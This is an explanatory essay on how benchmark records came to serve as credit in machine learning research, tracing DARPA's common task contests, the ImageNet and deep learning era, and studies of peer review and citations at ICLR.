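# State-of-the-art benchmark results as the credit currency of machine learning research

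## What is a state-of-the-art result, and what does it earn its author?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets or sets of tasks with an agreed metric for scoring a program's answers. The best score reported so far on a benchmark, or the method that holds it, is the state of the art (SOTA), and a result that beats it is a record. Oh (2026), in *Position*, looked at papers from major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that the share claiming state-of-the-art performance in the abstract often exceeds 30%.

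A record can bring its author credit in the form of publication, citations, prizes, jobs and reputation. The custom of judging new work by its benchmark scores took hold in the late 1980s with American defence funding. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of the practice, calls it an "iron rule", under which the case for a new algorithm rests largely on its beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. How far the rule is justified depends on what a record shows, which a small example can illustrate.

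### A results table

Suppose a research group has built a program that names the object in a photograph, and wants to compare it with earlier programs. The group can use two benchmarks, Signs and Birds (both fictional, like all the numbers below). Signs contains photographs of street signs, and Birds contains photographs of birds. A person has labeled every photograph with the correct name.

The makers of each collection divided it into two parts before releasing it. The larger part is the training data, which researchers may use however they like to train a method. The rest is the test set, which is used only for scoring. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) explain why the field settled on this arrangement. The best test of a method would use fresh examples every time, but collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, so researchers hold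 back one portion and reuse it. A benchmark's division is permanent, so every method is scored on the same examples.

The metric here is accuracy, the percentage of test photographs that a method names correctly. In symbols, a method f that faces n test photographs has the error

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct name, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Accuracy is 1 minus that error. The group runs its program and puts the following table in its paper:

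| Method | Signs, accuracy in % (10,000 test photographs) | Birds, accuracy in % (1,000 test photographs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 88.0 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| Previous state of the art | 93.2 | 78.4 | 85.8 |
| **New method** | **94.0** | **78.2** | **86.1** |

A baseline is an earlier or simpler method that authors compare a new one against. The first row shows how well a simple approach does, and the second row is the one to beat. The new method beats it on Signs and on the average of the two columns, but falls short on Birds by 0.2 points, or two photographs. The group will probably write "state of the art on Signs" in its abstract, and that claim would be true.

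If the result becomes well known, it will also enter a leaderboard, a public table that ranks methods by score. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, describe the usual entry as four items: task, dataset, metric and score. The new method's entry would therefore reduce the paper to "sign recognition, Signs, accuracy, 94.0". Timmer and colleagues also reviewed software that compiles leaderboards automatically. Most of it takes only the best result from each paper, so a lower-scoring method from the same paper would usually be left out.

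### What the table establishes, and what readers infer

The table shows that the new method named 9,400 street signs correctly, while its predecessor named 9,320. By itself, this result applies only to those 10,000 photographs. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for extending it to photographs that nobody has yet taken. The test data must be independent of the methods, so that no method has trained on the test photographs. The photographs must be independent draws from the same population. And there must be enough of them for the average error on the test set to be close to the average error on the whole population.

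If all three hold, the result is worth knowing because the group can expect its method to make fewer mistakes than these competitors on this problem. Any claim about "image recognition" in general needs further assumptions about how well Signs represents that ability. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where a score on an IQ test is likewise distinct from intelligence.

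Readers tend to infer more from a results table than the three conditions support. When a paper calls a method state of the art, Oh suggests, readers may expect a better average score, a lead large enough to matter, wins on most of the tasks, and a ranking that would survive small changes to the benchmark. Current practice is to check only the average. In the invented table, the new method has the better average, but it leads by only 0.3 points and wins on one dataset out of two, and deleting the Signs column puts the old method back on top. Part of a lead may also be due to chance, since ranking by noisy scores rewards luck along with ability, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out for language model leaderboards.

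The extra 80 street signs may not all come from the paper's new idea, even though the row is labelled "new method". The group may also have used a larger model, more training data or more thorough tuning than its predecessor did. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), which argues that the field should value ideas above scores, complains that when benchmark research combines several changes, nobody can tell which of them raised the score. Authors can address this in part with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time and measures how far the score falls, but a results table like the one above doesn't include one.

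A higher score is still some evidence of a better method. Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviews what happened when researchers tested image-recognition methods on new datasets. The scores changed, even between similar datasets, but the methods mostly kept the same order. Methods that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely kept their places on the much bigger ImageNet benchmark. The ranking also held on a dataset that researchers had built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Hardt does not extend this finding to the benchmarks for today's language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

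### How machine learning publishes

The group now wants to publish. Machine learning has journals that accept papers all year, and NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, will feature 88 papers from three of them at its meeting this December. But conferences are the main outlet, and each has one deadline a year. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of May 4 for abstracts and May 6 for full papers, with decisions due on September 24. According to the NeurIPS (2026) calendar, authors received their reviews on July 22 and had one week, from July 27, to discuss them with the reviewers. A group that misses the May deadline waits a year or tries another conference.

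The reviewers are volunteers, and many have submitted papers of their own. NeurIPS uses this to press them to finish their reviews. Under its main-track handbook (2026), reviewers who are also authors cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they have handed in the ones they owe, or until the last two days of the reply period. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors do not learn who the reviewers are, and reviewers are not supposed to find out who the authors are. Each reviewer rates a paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 to 6. The form has no separate entry for beating the state of the art, but *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) calls state-of-the-art performance a key factor in peer review.

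Authors don't have to wait for the decision to publicize their work. They can post a preprint, a public version of the paper that has not been reviewed, on a repository such as arXiv or on their own website. NeurIPS allows this even though a preprint carries the authors' names, but asks reviewers not to look for preprints. One reason the handbook gives for allowing them is that authors want the "date-stamp" of a public preprint.

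An accepted paper is valuable partly because most submissions are rejected. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large conference, received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). It accepted 3,703 papers in 2025, or 31.7%, and the rate has stayed between 26% and 33% since 2018. The effect of acceptance on a career is harder to measure. A common account of science in general, which the 4gravitons blog post *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024) repeats before questioning it, is that recognition brings grants and better positions, and that scientists who get less recognition than they deserve miss out on both. This account doesn't include an estimate of how much one machine learning paper helps. The conferences do at least have ties to the job market. NeurIPS runs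 a career site alongside its 2026 meeting, open from September to January, and requires every author to keep an up-to-date profile listing publications and employer.

### Why a record works as credit

A reviewer with a stack of papers would need expertise and an afternoon to judge whether the new method in the invented table rests on a good idea, but can see in a second that 94.0 is higher than 93.2 and confirm the 93.2 by opening the earlier paper. This check is quick because it shows only that the claimed number is higher than the old one. Confirming that the method really scores 94.0 requires running it, and NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code but doesn't require reviewers to look at it.

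The number also lets a hiring committee or a journalist compare two groups on different continents with unrelated methods, as long as both report accuracy on Signs. Many papers can be compared this way. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 published papers with results on CIFAR-10 alone.

The first group to post a score of 94.0 holds the record from that day, whatever a conference decides months later. A few weeks can decide whether another group's score counts as an advance. Under NeurIPS rules, papers that appeared online after March 1, 2026, whether preprints or published papers, generally count as "contemporaneous" with a submission in May, so reviewers should not reject the submission because such a paper did better. If a rival posts 94.0 in February, a group that submits 93.8 in May has to explain its lower score. If the rival posts in April, the group should still discuss the result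 but is largely safe from rejection on that basis.

Scientists have long fought over who made a discovery first because, by custom, that person gets the prestige, a norm known as the priority rule. According to an article in Scientific American, the rule's main attraction is that it pushes scientists to publish, since a finding earns them nothing until they share it. Its drawback is that a winner-take-all prize can encourage secrecy. Both points apply to benchmark records, since an unposted score earns no credit and second place earns little.

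Records and discoveries differ in how the community settles a claim. *Point of View*, an article on priority in the life sciences, contrasts scientific priority with patents. An office grants or refuses a patent under written guidelines. Scientific priority has no such formal process. It emerges as scientists credit one another, which can take years of argument over who found what. A record is closer to a patent in this respect, because the benchmark provides a written test that a result either passes or fails.

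They differ even more in how long the credit lasts. The first person to make a discovery keeps the credit for it, and someone who makes it again gets little. A record holder loses the title as soon as someone else sets a new record. If another group posts 94.1 on Signs next month, the group that scored 94.0 keeps its publication and citations but no longer holds the state of the art. Researchers can therefore keep earning the same title on a benchmark for as long as the best score can be improved. Little room is left on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used for some years to test new techniques. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved.

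Some models still receive credit after others beat their records. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had the best known performance on ImageNet when it appeared. Later networks overtook it, yet Hardt and Recht still describe it as pivotal to the wave of deep learning that followed. This lasting credit is for showing other researchers what they could do. It resembles credit for a discovery, although the same paper also reported a score.

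### Four things that one bold row can stand for

A reader who sees the new method's row in bold may take it as evidence of any or all of the following.

- A higher score: the method did better than earlier ones on a named benchmark, under that benchmark's conditions.
- A new method: the authors did something that nobody had done before, whatever it scored.
- A useful method: other people can use it to do something they want done, at a cost they are willing to pay.
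- An important result: it makes a difference to what others can understand or do.

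## How did benchmark records become the field's test of a contribution?

The practice of judging research by benchmark scores took hold in speech recognition. By the 1980s, researchers in that field had lacked funders' trust for more than a decade.

### How speech research lost its funders

In 1966, John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies. Three years later he sent a much harsher letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for "turning water into gasoline" did, and he blamed "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" who relied on glamour and deceit. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a sociological history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) report that Pierce's criticism largely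 ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one speech effort in the early 1970s.

Other AI researchers kept their funding for longer. Their main funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military and had little idea what its money was producing. One of its early directors of computing had the motto "Fund people, not projects!", and from 1963 DARPA gave a few leading laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, grant holders kept a code of silence about one another's failures, so managers watched presentations for "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

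Most of this money went to symbolic AI, in which researchers write down rules for a program to follow. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules that specialists enter by hand. Companies promised far more than expert systems could deliver, and in the late 1980s investors and funders pulled out. DARPA still wanted machines that could transcribe speech, translate documents and recognize objects, but it now needed a way to tell whether anyone was getting closer to building them.

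### The common task method

In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager with a small budget for speech research, proposed a contest in which DARPA would set a task and research groups would compete for the highest score on recordings that none of them had heard. His colleague Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987.

DARPA chose the task and paid for recorded speech that every team could train on. For TIMIT, one such collection from those years, Texas Instruments recorded the speakers and MIT transcribed the recordings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that did not compete, scored each program by the share of words it transcribed correctly. According to Koch and Peterson, the winner got the grant, but every team had to share its methods. The linguist Mark Liberman later named this arrangement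 the common task framework, also called the common task method.

This would appeal to a funder with Pierce's letter in mind. Teams couldn't impress DARPA with a staged demonstration, because they didn't choose the test recordings. A manager without technical training could read the results and compare scores from successive years to see how much progress the funding had produced. The losing teams' grants weren't wasted either, since everyone learned what those teams had tried.

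Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, places the episode in a longer history of measurement. The historian Theodore Porter found that the US Army Corps of Engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis only when politicians and rival agencies challenged its expertise and no longer took its engineers' word. Campolo thinks speech research was in the same weak position after Pierce's letter.

The contest also settled a scientific argument that years of debate had left open. In 1987 Wayne compared a Carnegie Mellon University program built on hand-written rules with one from BBN Technologies that used a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as the audible result of a chain of unobserved states and learns the probabilities from recorded examples. These models dated from the 1960s, and Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had spent years developing them for speech. Linguists who preferred theory dismissed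 them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's entry. BBN won narrowly, which might have been a fluke, but in 1988, with five more teams in the contest, the statistical approach won decisively. Counting correct words had settled the question, even though everyone involved knew it was a crude measure that treats trivial and crucial words alike.

Researchers at first disliked formal evaluation, and one told Liberman it was "like being in first grade again". Liberman then noticed that the people who had objected to annual scoring were scoring themselves each time they changed a program. He compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. DARPA had introduced the scoring to discipline researchers, but they came to want it for its own sake, which helps explain why it outlived the contests.

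Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles behind DARPA's benchmarks in 1959, in a doctoral thesis on recognizing handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers. Researchers made some use of benchmarks in the 1960s but little in the 1970s. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA with having the authority and money to make benchmarking a norm.

### Benchmarks without a referee

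The method soon spread beyond DARPA's contests. Also in 1987, David Aha and fellow students at the University of California, Irvine, opened a public archive of machine learning datasets so anyone could test a method on data others had used. In 1993, researchers at Bell Labs adapted a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST. Conferences began to host competitions, and companies began to sponsor them. Leaderboards recorded the best score over time, and researchers came to see a small rise as steady progress and a large jump as a sign of a major innovation.

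Public benchmarks often lacked the independent scoring that DARPA had required. In its speech contests, a neutral body held the test recordings and did the scoring. With a public benchmark, authors could download the test set, test on it as many times as they liked and report their own scores. Statisticians advised keeping the test set locked away, but machine learning practitioners "did the opposite", Moritz Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

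Through the 1990s, a high score was only one of several things that could count in a paper's favor. Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Theorists also studied how simple a method was and how much computing it took. Several families of methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, were each popular for a time, but none was much more accurate than the others.

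That changed with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that paid online workers had labeled by the objects in them. By 2012, researchers could train programs on about 1.3 million of these photographs. In the annual ImageNet competition, each program could offer five labels per test photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. The 2012 winner, a neural network from the University of Toronto called AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

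A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts its parameters, the strengths of the connections between units. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, and the main difference was size. According to Koch and Peterson, LeCun's network had three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training a network that large was practical because AlexNet's makers used graphics cards designed for video games. Larger networks trained on more data then set record after record, and this approach, called deep learning, came to dominate the field.

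ImageNet also changed who competed. Companies competed to build programs that could best distinguish similar dog breeds, such as Blenheim Spaniels and Welsh Springers, and Google, Facebook and others hired leading neural network researchers from universities. Koch and Peterson, citing Koch's earlier work with other colleagues, report that industry and elite universities came to produce most of the benchmarks used across the field. The power to choose the task had passed largely from the funder to organizations that were also competing.

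Language researchers then built suites, which combine several tests into one score. GLUE, released in 2018, covered nine language-understanding tasks. Its makers kept the test answers private and scored entries on a server, so entrants did not grade their own results. They described the overall score as "a single number target metric" and computed it as the plain average of the task scores, a choice that Campolo calls somewhat arbitrary. Programs soon passed the estimated score of non-expert humans, so in 2019 the makers released a harder suite, SuperGLUE, and researchers continued competing for records on it.

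Papers with Code made those records easy for authors and reviewers to look up. The website started in 2018 as a list of papers with links to their code, and grew into a collection of leaderboards for thousands of datasets. Facebook, now Meta, took the site over in 2019 and closed it in July 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, opened Trending Papers as its successor. That page was a feed of papers attracting attention, so it replaced the site's links to code more than its leaderboards.

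By then benchmark scores had an audience well outside research. Technology executives quote their companies' results on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release a model. Many are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics. The study concludes that companies use these scores more to position a product in the market than to measure it in a standard way. DARPA had adopted scores because it did not trust researchers' descriptions of their own work, and the contests limited researchers' freedom to present that work as they liked. Companies regain some of that freedom by choosing which scores to publish.

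### Koch and Peterson's three eras

Koch and Peterson offer the fullest explanation of this history. They interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST staff who introduced the contests, inventors of major algorithms, researchers at technology companies, and critics of deep learning. They also used archives and counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 publications from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018.

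They base their argument on a distinction between two ways of judging scientific work. In *organic* evaluation, reviewers and readers weigh a claim on many grounds, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and explanatory power, and agreement builds over years as other scientists adopt or ignore the idea. In *formal* evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few measures in advance, and the verdict is quick and clear. Most sciences use both. Organic evaluation suits basic research, and formal evaluation suits applied work such as clinical trials.

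During the first era, from 1956 to the late 1980s, organic evaluation never worked well in AI. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, so they could not agree on what made a good theory of it. John McCarthy favored formal logic, Marvin Minsky favored the interaction of many limited modules, and their followers formed separate camps. Computers were too weak to test either view beyond toy problems, and leaders kept funders interested with predictions. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years.

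In the benchmarking era, from 1987 to 2011, scores replaced this slow and failing search for consensus. Researchers no longer had to agree about the mind, only that a program was better at transcription if it transcribed more words correctly. But they lost control over their own agenda, because the funder chose the tasks. Koch and Peterson call the machine learning of this period "incredibly productive". Several rival methods flourished side by side, since any method with a competitive score was worth considering.

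In the deep learning era, from 2012 to 2021, the same system produced what they call an epistemic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop can give huge harvests at the expense of variety. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the field as a whole was growing fast, the other approaches' share of publications shrank.

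In their account, several causes worked together. Neural networks improved reliably with more data and computing power, which other methods could not use to the same extent. Large technology companies had both, and preferred a predictable gain to a risky new idea. An anonymous scientist at Apple told them that improvements from scale might shrink, "but at least you are guaranteed". Researchers needed state-of-the-art accuracy for a high-status publication, so the safest course was to make a small change to the method that held the record. Reviewers also had less to judge apart from the score, because nobody could explain in detail how a large network reached its answers.

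Some researchers objected at the time. Accepting a prize at NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why their methods worked. LeCun replied that preferring weaker methods because they come with a theory is like looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, changes the causal claim in its abstract. In 2024 the authors traced the monoculture to a new idea of scientific progress in the 1980s and wrote that benchmarking "set the stage" for deep learning. The later version describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made organic evaluation harder, which led researchers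 to rely on benchmarks even more. The 2024 text already included the opacity argument, but the later version gives it equal weight.

Koch and Peterson also changed the broader lesson they draw. In the abstract of their first version, they present AI as a challenge to the belief that science needs basic, exploratory research. In the new abstract, they focus on systems of evaluation and warn that formal scoring could narrow other creative fields, such as law and art, as AI spreads into them. Both versions cover the same period and use the same kinds of evidence. The revised account fits the history better because benchmarking existed for 25 years without a monoculture, and the need for another factor can explain the delay.

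### Why defenders think the method worked

Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks, including the claim that they give big companies an advantage. He still thinks that anyone who believes AI has made progress must admit that benchmarks "have, in some sense, worked". His explanation starts with the fact that researchers may use any method, with or without a theory behind it, and that benchmarks are the only check on their work. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this "iron rule" from him, and their slides summarize it as "Whatever works, judged by benchmark results."

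Judging contributions by benchmark results lets researchers cooperate even when they disagree about almost everything. BBN could win with hidden Markov models without first persuading the linguists who scorned them to change their views on language. A newcomer with a strange idea can earn credit with a good score, even without a reputation. This way of judging work also directs thousands of groups to the same problem, so each can start from the best method so far.

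Hardt acknowledges that nobody planned this. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers reused public test sets despite the risks identified in statistical theory. He credits the ImageNet-era benchmarks with stable rankings, but he doesn't claim that their past success proves the next benchmark will work.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, emphasizes sharing more than the score. He uses the term *frictionless reproducibility* for a state in which researchers share their data and code that others can run at once, and compete on common challenges. When all three conditions are met, a group can download a rival's work, confirm the result, and start to improve it the same day. In older sciences, this might take months of exchanging letters and rebuilding equipment. In Donoho's account, researchers use the leaderboard to see which work to copy, and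 progress is fast because copying is easy. His explanation also fits the DARPA contests, where every team had to share its methods.

Donoho claimed in an earlier paper, which Campolo quotes, that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task method systematically. The most famous example since then is protein structure prediction, where biologists had run a shared challenge called CASP since 1994. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold far outperformed earlier methods in CASP, and two of its makers won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

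The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the common task method caused the successes. Organizers can only set up a common task where answers are easy to check and data are plentiful, and machine learning would probably do well on such problems anyway. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a common task contest that sociologists ran in 2017, every program did poorly at predicting how young people's lives would turn out. Donoho did not say that the method always succeeds, but the contest shows that a shared dataset and a score are not enough when the data may not contain the answer.

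### Did benchmarks cause the monoculture, or did deep learning deserve to win?

A simpler explanation for what happened after 2012 is that researchers moved to deep learning because it was better. A lead of 11 percentage points on ImageNet would have persuaded people under almost any system of evaluation. Similar gains followed in speech and language. AlphaFold then beat the specialists on a problem that biologists had chosen for their own reasons.

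The record of the contests is also evidence against the idea that benchmarks are conservative by nature. The speech contests of 1987 and 1988 raised the standing of a statistical method that theorists looked down on. Neural networks were out of favor in 2012, partly because they were so hard to train, and results on ImageNet brought them back. In both cases, benchmark scores changed prevailing opinion faster than peer review was likely to.

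Koch and Peterson don't dispute that deep learning was more accurate, but they argue that accuracy is only part of what makes a method better. Large networks need more data and electricity than the methods they displaced, and are harder to explain. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, but in their view biologists are no closer to knowing how a protein folds. If the field had given more credit for explanation or for using less data and electricity, more people might have kept working on other approaches, even after AlexNet. Deep learning won on accuracy in both explanations, which differ on what would have happened if researchers had also gained credit for other things.

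The paper counts cannot settle that. They show when deep learning rose, but both explanations predict a rise after 2012. They also depend on what counts as one approach. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, displaced the recurrent networks that had long been standard for text, but a count of "deep learning" papers misses this change because it includes both. Retellings can also mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the criticism, repeats the claim that the older methods "rapidly faded away". Koch and Peterson use similar words, but their graph shows that output from those methods stayed level while the field grew. They note that millions of data scientists and academics still use the older tools where a large network is impractical or other qualities matter more.

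Better evidence would come from comparing research communities that had the same technology but rewarded different work. Some judge papers mainly by benchmark records, while others, such as parts of statistics, give more weight to theory or interpretation. If deep learning took over equally fast in both, its merits are probably enough to explain the change. If older methods remained common only where records mattered less, Koch and Peterson's case is stronger, although the comparison would have to account for the different problems these communities work on.

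Researchers could test the neglected methods more directly by giving an alternative as much computing, data and engineering time as neural networks have had, and seeing whether it catches up. But 14 years of work have gone into chips, software and training tricks for neural networks, so a short trial would favor neural networks and a long one would be expensive.

Organizers could also rank methods on a major benchmark by accuracy for a fixed amount of data or electricity. If authors gained as much credit for that record as for the usual one, and the reward had been narrowing their choice of methods, that choice should broaden. If entrants still submitted large neural networks and still won with them, the simpler explanation would look right.

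## How far do publication and recognition depend on setting a record?

Most papers accepted at the leading machine learning conferences don't mention the state of the art in their abstracts. Authors can therefore publish without advertising a record, but a record may still improve their chances of acceptance and bring them more recognition afterwards. The evidence comes from counts of published abstracts, what researchers say about their reviewers, and statistical studies of a conference that makes its reviews public.

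### How often accepted papers mention the state of the art

Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six conferences for "state of the art", "SOTA" and similar spellings. ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS cover all of machine learning, and AAAI covers artificial intelligence more broadly. CVPR specializes in computer vision and ACL in language. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that matched at each conference.

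| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 53.3 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 41.2 |
| AAAI | 36.8 | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 36.4 |
| ACL | 32.7 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| ICLR | 28.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.4 |
| NeurIPS | 25.0 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| ICML | 22.3 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 21.7 | 23.4 |

Use of the term varies a lot by field. In 2021 it appeared in more than half of CVPR abstracts but fewer than a quarter of ICML abstracts. By 2025 the share had fallen by 12 percentage points at CVPR and 13 at ACL, but had risen slightly at NeurIPS and ICML. The number of such abstracts still doubled because the conferences grew so much. Oh's counts add up to 2,863 across the six conferences in 2021 (33% of accepted papers) and 5,974 in 2025 (29%).

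A keyword search is a rough way to count records. It would include an abstract reporting that state-of-the-art models fail a new test, although its authors claim no record. Oh suspects that the search may undercount, because it would miss an abstract that claims "the best performance".

Oh counted only accepted papers, so we can't tell from the table whether mentioning the state of the art helps a paper get in. At ICLR in 2025, 24% of accepted papers mentioned it. If only 10% of rejected papers did, the claim might be an advantage, but if 40% did, papers that made the claim would have been accepted less often than those that didn't. ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so anyone could run the same search on them. Even then, any difference might exist because groups with more computing power both set more records and write stronger papers.

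### What researchers say about their reviewers

In 2019 a reviewer for EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, ended a three-line review by saying that the paper's main weakness was that its results did not beat state-of-the-art models. Anna Rogers, a language processing researcher, opened a blog post about this kind of reviewing with a tweet complaining about the review. She blamed lazy reviewing, the flood of papers, and the glorification of benchmarks. The review is good evidence that some reviewers reason this way, but it doesn't show how many do, because people rarely tweet about reviewers who don't object to a missing record.

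In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly PhD students, about how they use leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on language said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, and one called it "a tradition". The two researchers in human-computer interaction reported no such pressure, and one explained that papers in that field can use older models. The two who worked on computer systems and privacy also felt no pressure, because their fields judge work on theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a method protects private data.

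Eight interviewees are too few to show how common the pressure is. The interviewers recruited them through one Canadian university and personal referrals, and did not check what they said about their reviews against the reviews themselves. The pattern is still useful because the fields differ in the expected direction, and it suggests which fields to compare to test Koch and Peterson's account of the monoculture.

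The language researchers said they had to compare their methods with the best existing ones, which is a weaker requirement than having to beat them. Readers need that comparison. If the invented results table left out the previous state of the art, they couldn't tell whether 94.0 on Signs was a good score. The EMNLP reviewer went further and treated a lower score as a reason to reject the paper.

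Oh argues that reviewers' routine requests to "compare with the latest SOTA" can push authors to pursue leaderboard positions, even if the reviewer only wanted a fuller table. Oh also argues that authors who describe their results cautiously lose out to bolder competitors. Both arguments are plausible, but Oh doesn't measure either effect.

### What ICLR's public reviews show

ICLR posts reviews, authors' replies and decisions online, including those for rejected papers, so researchers can look for what separates accepted submissions from rejected ones.

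Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, studied nearly 17,000 reviews from 2017 to 2020. They used keywords to find sentences about a paper's novelty, motivation, experiments, related work and presentation, and a language model to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. They then predicted the reviewer's score from these judgments and the reviewer's confidence, and removed one factor at a time to see which mattered. The average squared error rose from 0.24 to 0.86 without the comments on experiments, to 0.84 without the reviewer's confidence, and to 0.77 without the comments on novelty. It rose only to about 0.34 without the comments on any one of motivation, related work or presentation.

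This analysis shows only which comments help to predict a score, although Wang and colleagues call it a causality analysis. A reviewer who already dislikes a paper may look for faults in its experiments. The category of comments on experiments is also broad. Its keywords include "results", "data" and "evaluation", so it covers both praise for a record and a complaint about a missing dataset.

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label every strength and weakness that reviewers mentioned for 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. Complaints about novelty and contribution were the strongest predictor of a reviewer's first score, with an average coefficient of 0.47. Complaints about experiments came next, at 0.32, and praise for results had a coefficient of 0.19. The most common novelty complaints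 were that a paper overlapped with earlier work, lacked originality or made no clear contribution. Complaints about experiments concerned weak or missing baselines, too few datasets and missing ablations.

This suggests that reviewers care a great deal about originality and want to see a thorough comparison. Neither finding fits a simple rule that papers are accepted if they set a record and rejected if they don't. But the labels could hide much of a record's effect. GPT-4o could label a large improvement either as a substantial gain under "results" or as a clear improvement over earlier work under "novelty and contribution", and a small one either as a marginal result or as an incremental contribution. Some of the weight on novelty may therefore come from benchmark scores. The model also left much unexplained. On a scale from 0 to 1, it achieved 0.49 at sorting reviews into four bands by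 review score, only slightly better than the 0.43 it reached from the length of the comments alone.

In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined final decisions on more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material were accepted 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest. Papers with more tables and equations got higher scores for contribution. This is the study's closest evidence on the effect of setting a record, but it is only loosely related, because the researchers counted tables without checking whether the new method had the best results.

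None of these three studies isolates the effect of setting a record. To do that, researchers would have to check whether each submission beat the best earlier score, then compare papers that were otherwise similar. An experiment could give a clearer answer. Two groups of reviewers could read the same paper, with the new method 0.3 points ahead of the state of the art in one version and 0.3 points behind in the other. Any consistent difference in their ratings would then be due to the record.

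### Citations and adoption

Review scores only loosely predict recognition after publication. Wang and colleagues looked up the citations of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019, including rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Papers with higher review scores had more citations on average, but individual papers varied widely, and many rejected ones were heavily cited. Reviewers were also more likely to have disagreed about highly cited papers. The study counted citations only up to January 2020, so the newest papers had little time to be cited.

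Wang and colleagues didn't mark which papers had set records, so their data can't show whether records bring citations. One reason to expect that they do is that a group claiming a new record has to include the old one in its results table, and will normally cite the paper it came from. That paper would then gain citations from competitors even if none of them used its method or learned anything from it. If this effect is large, citation counts would partly reflect leaderboard position and would not be independent evidence that a record was important.

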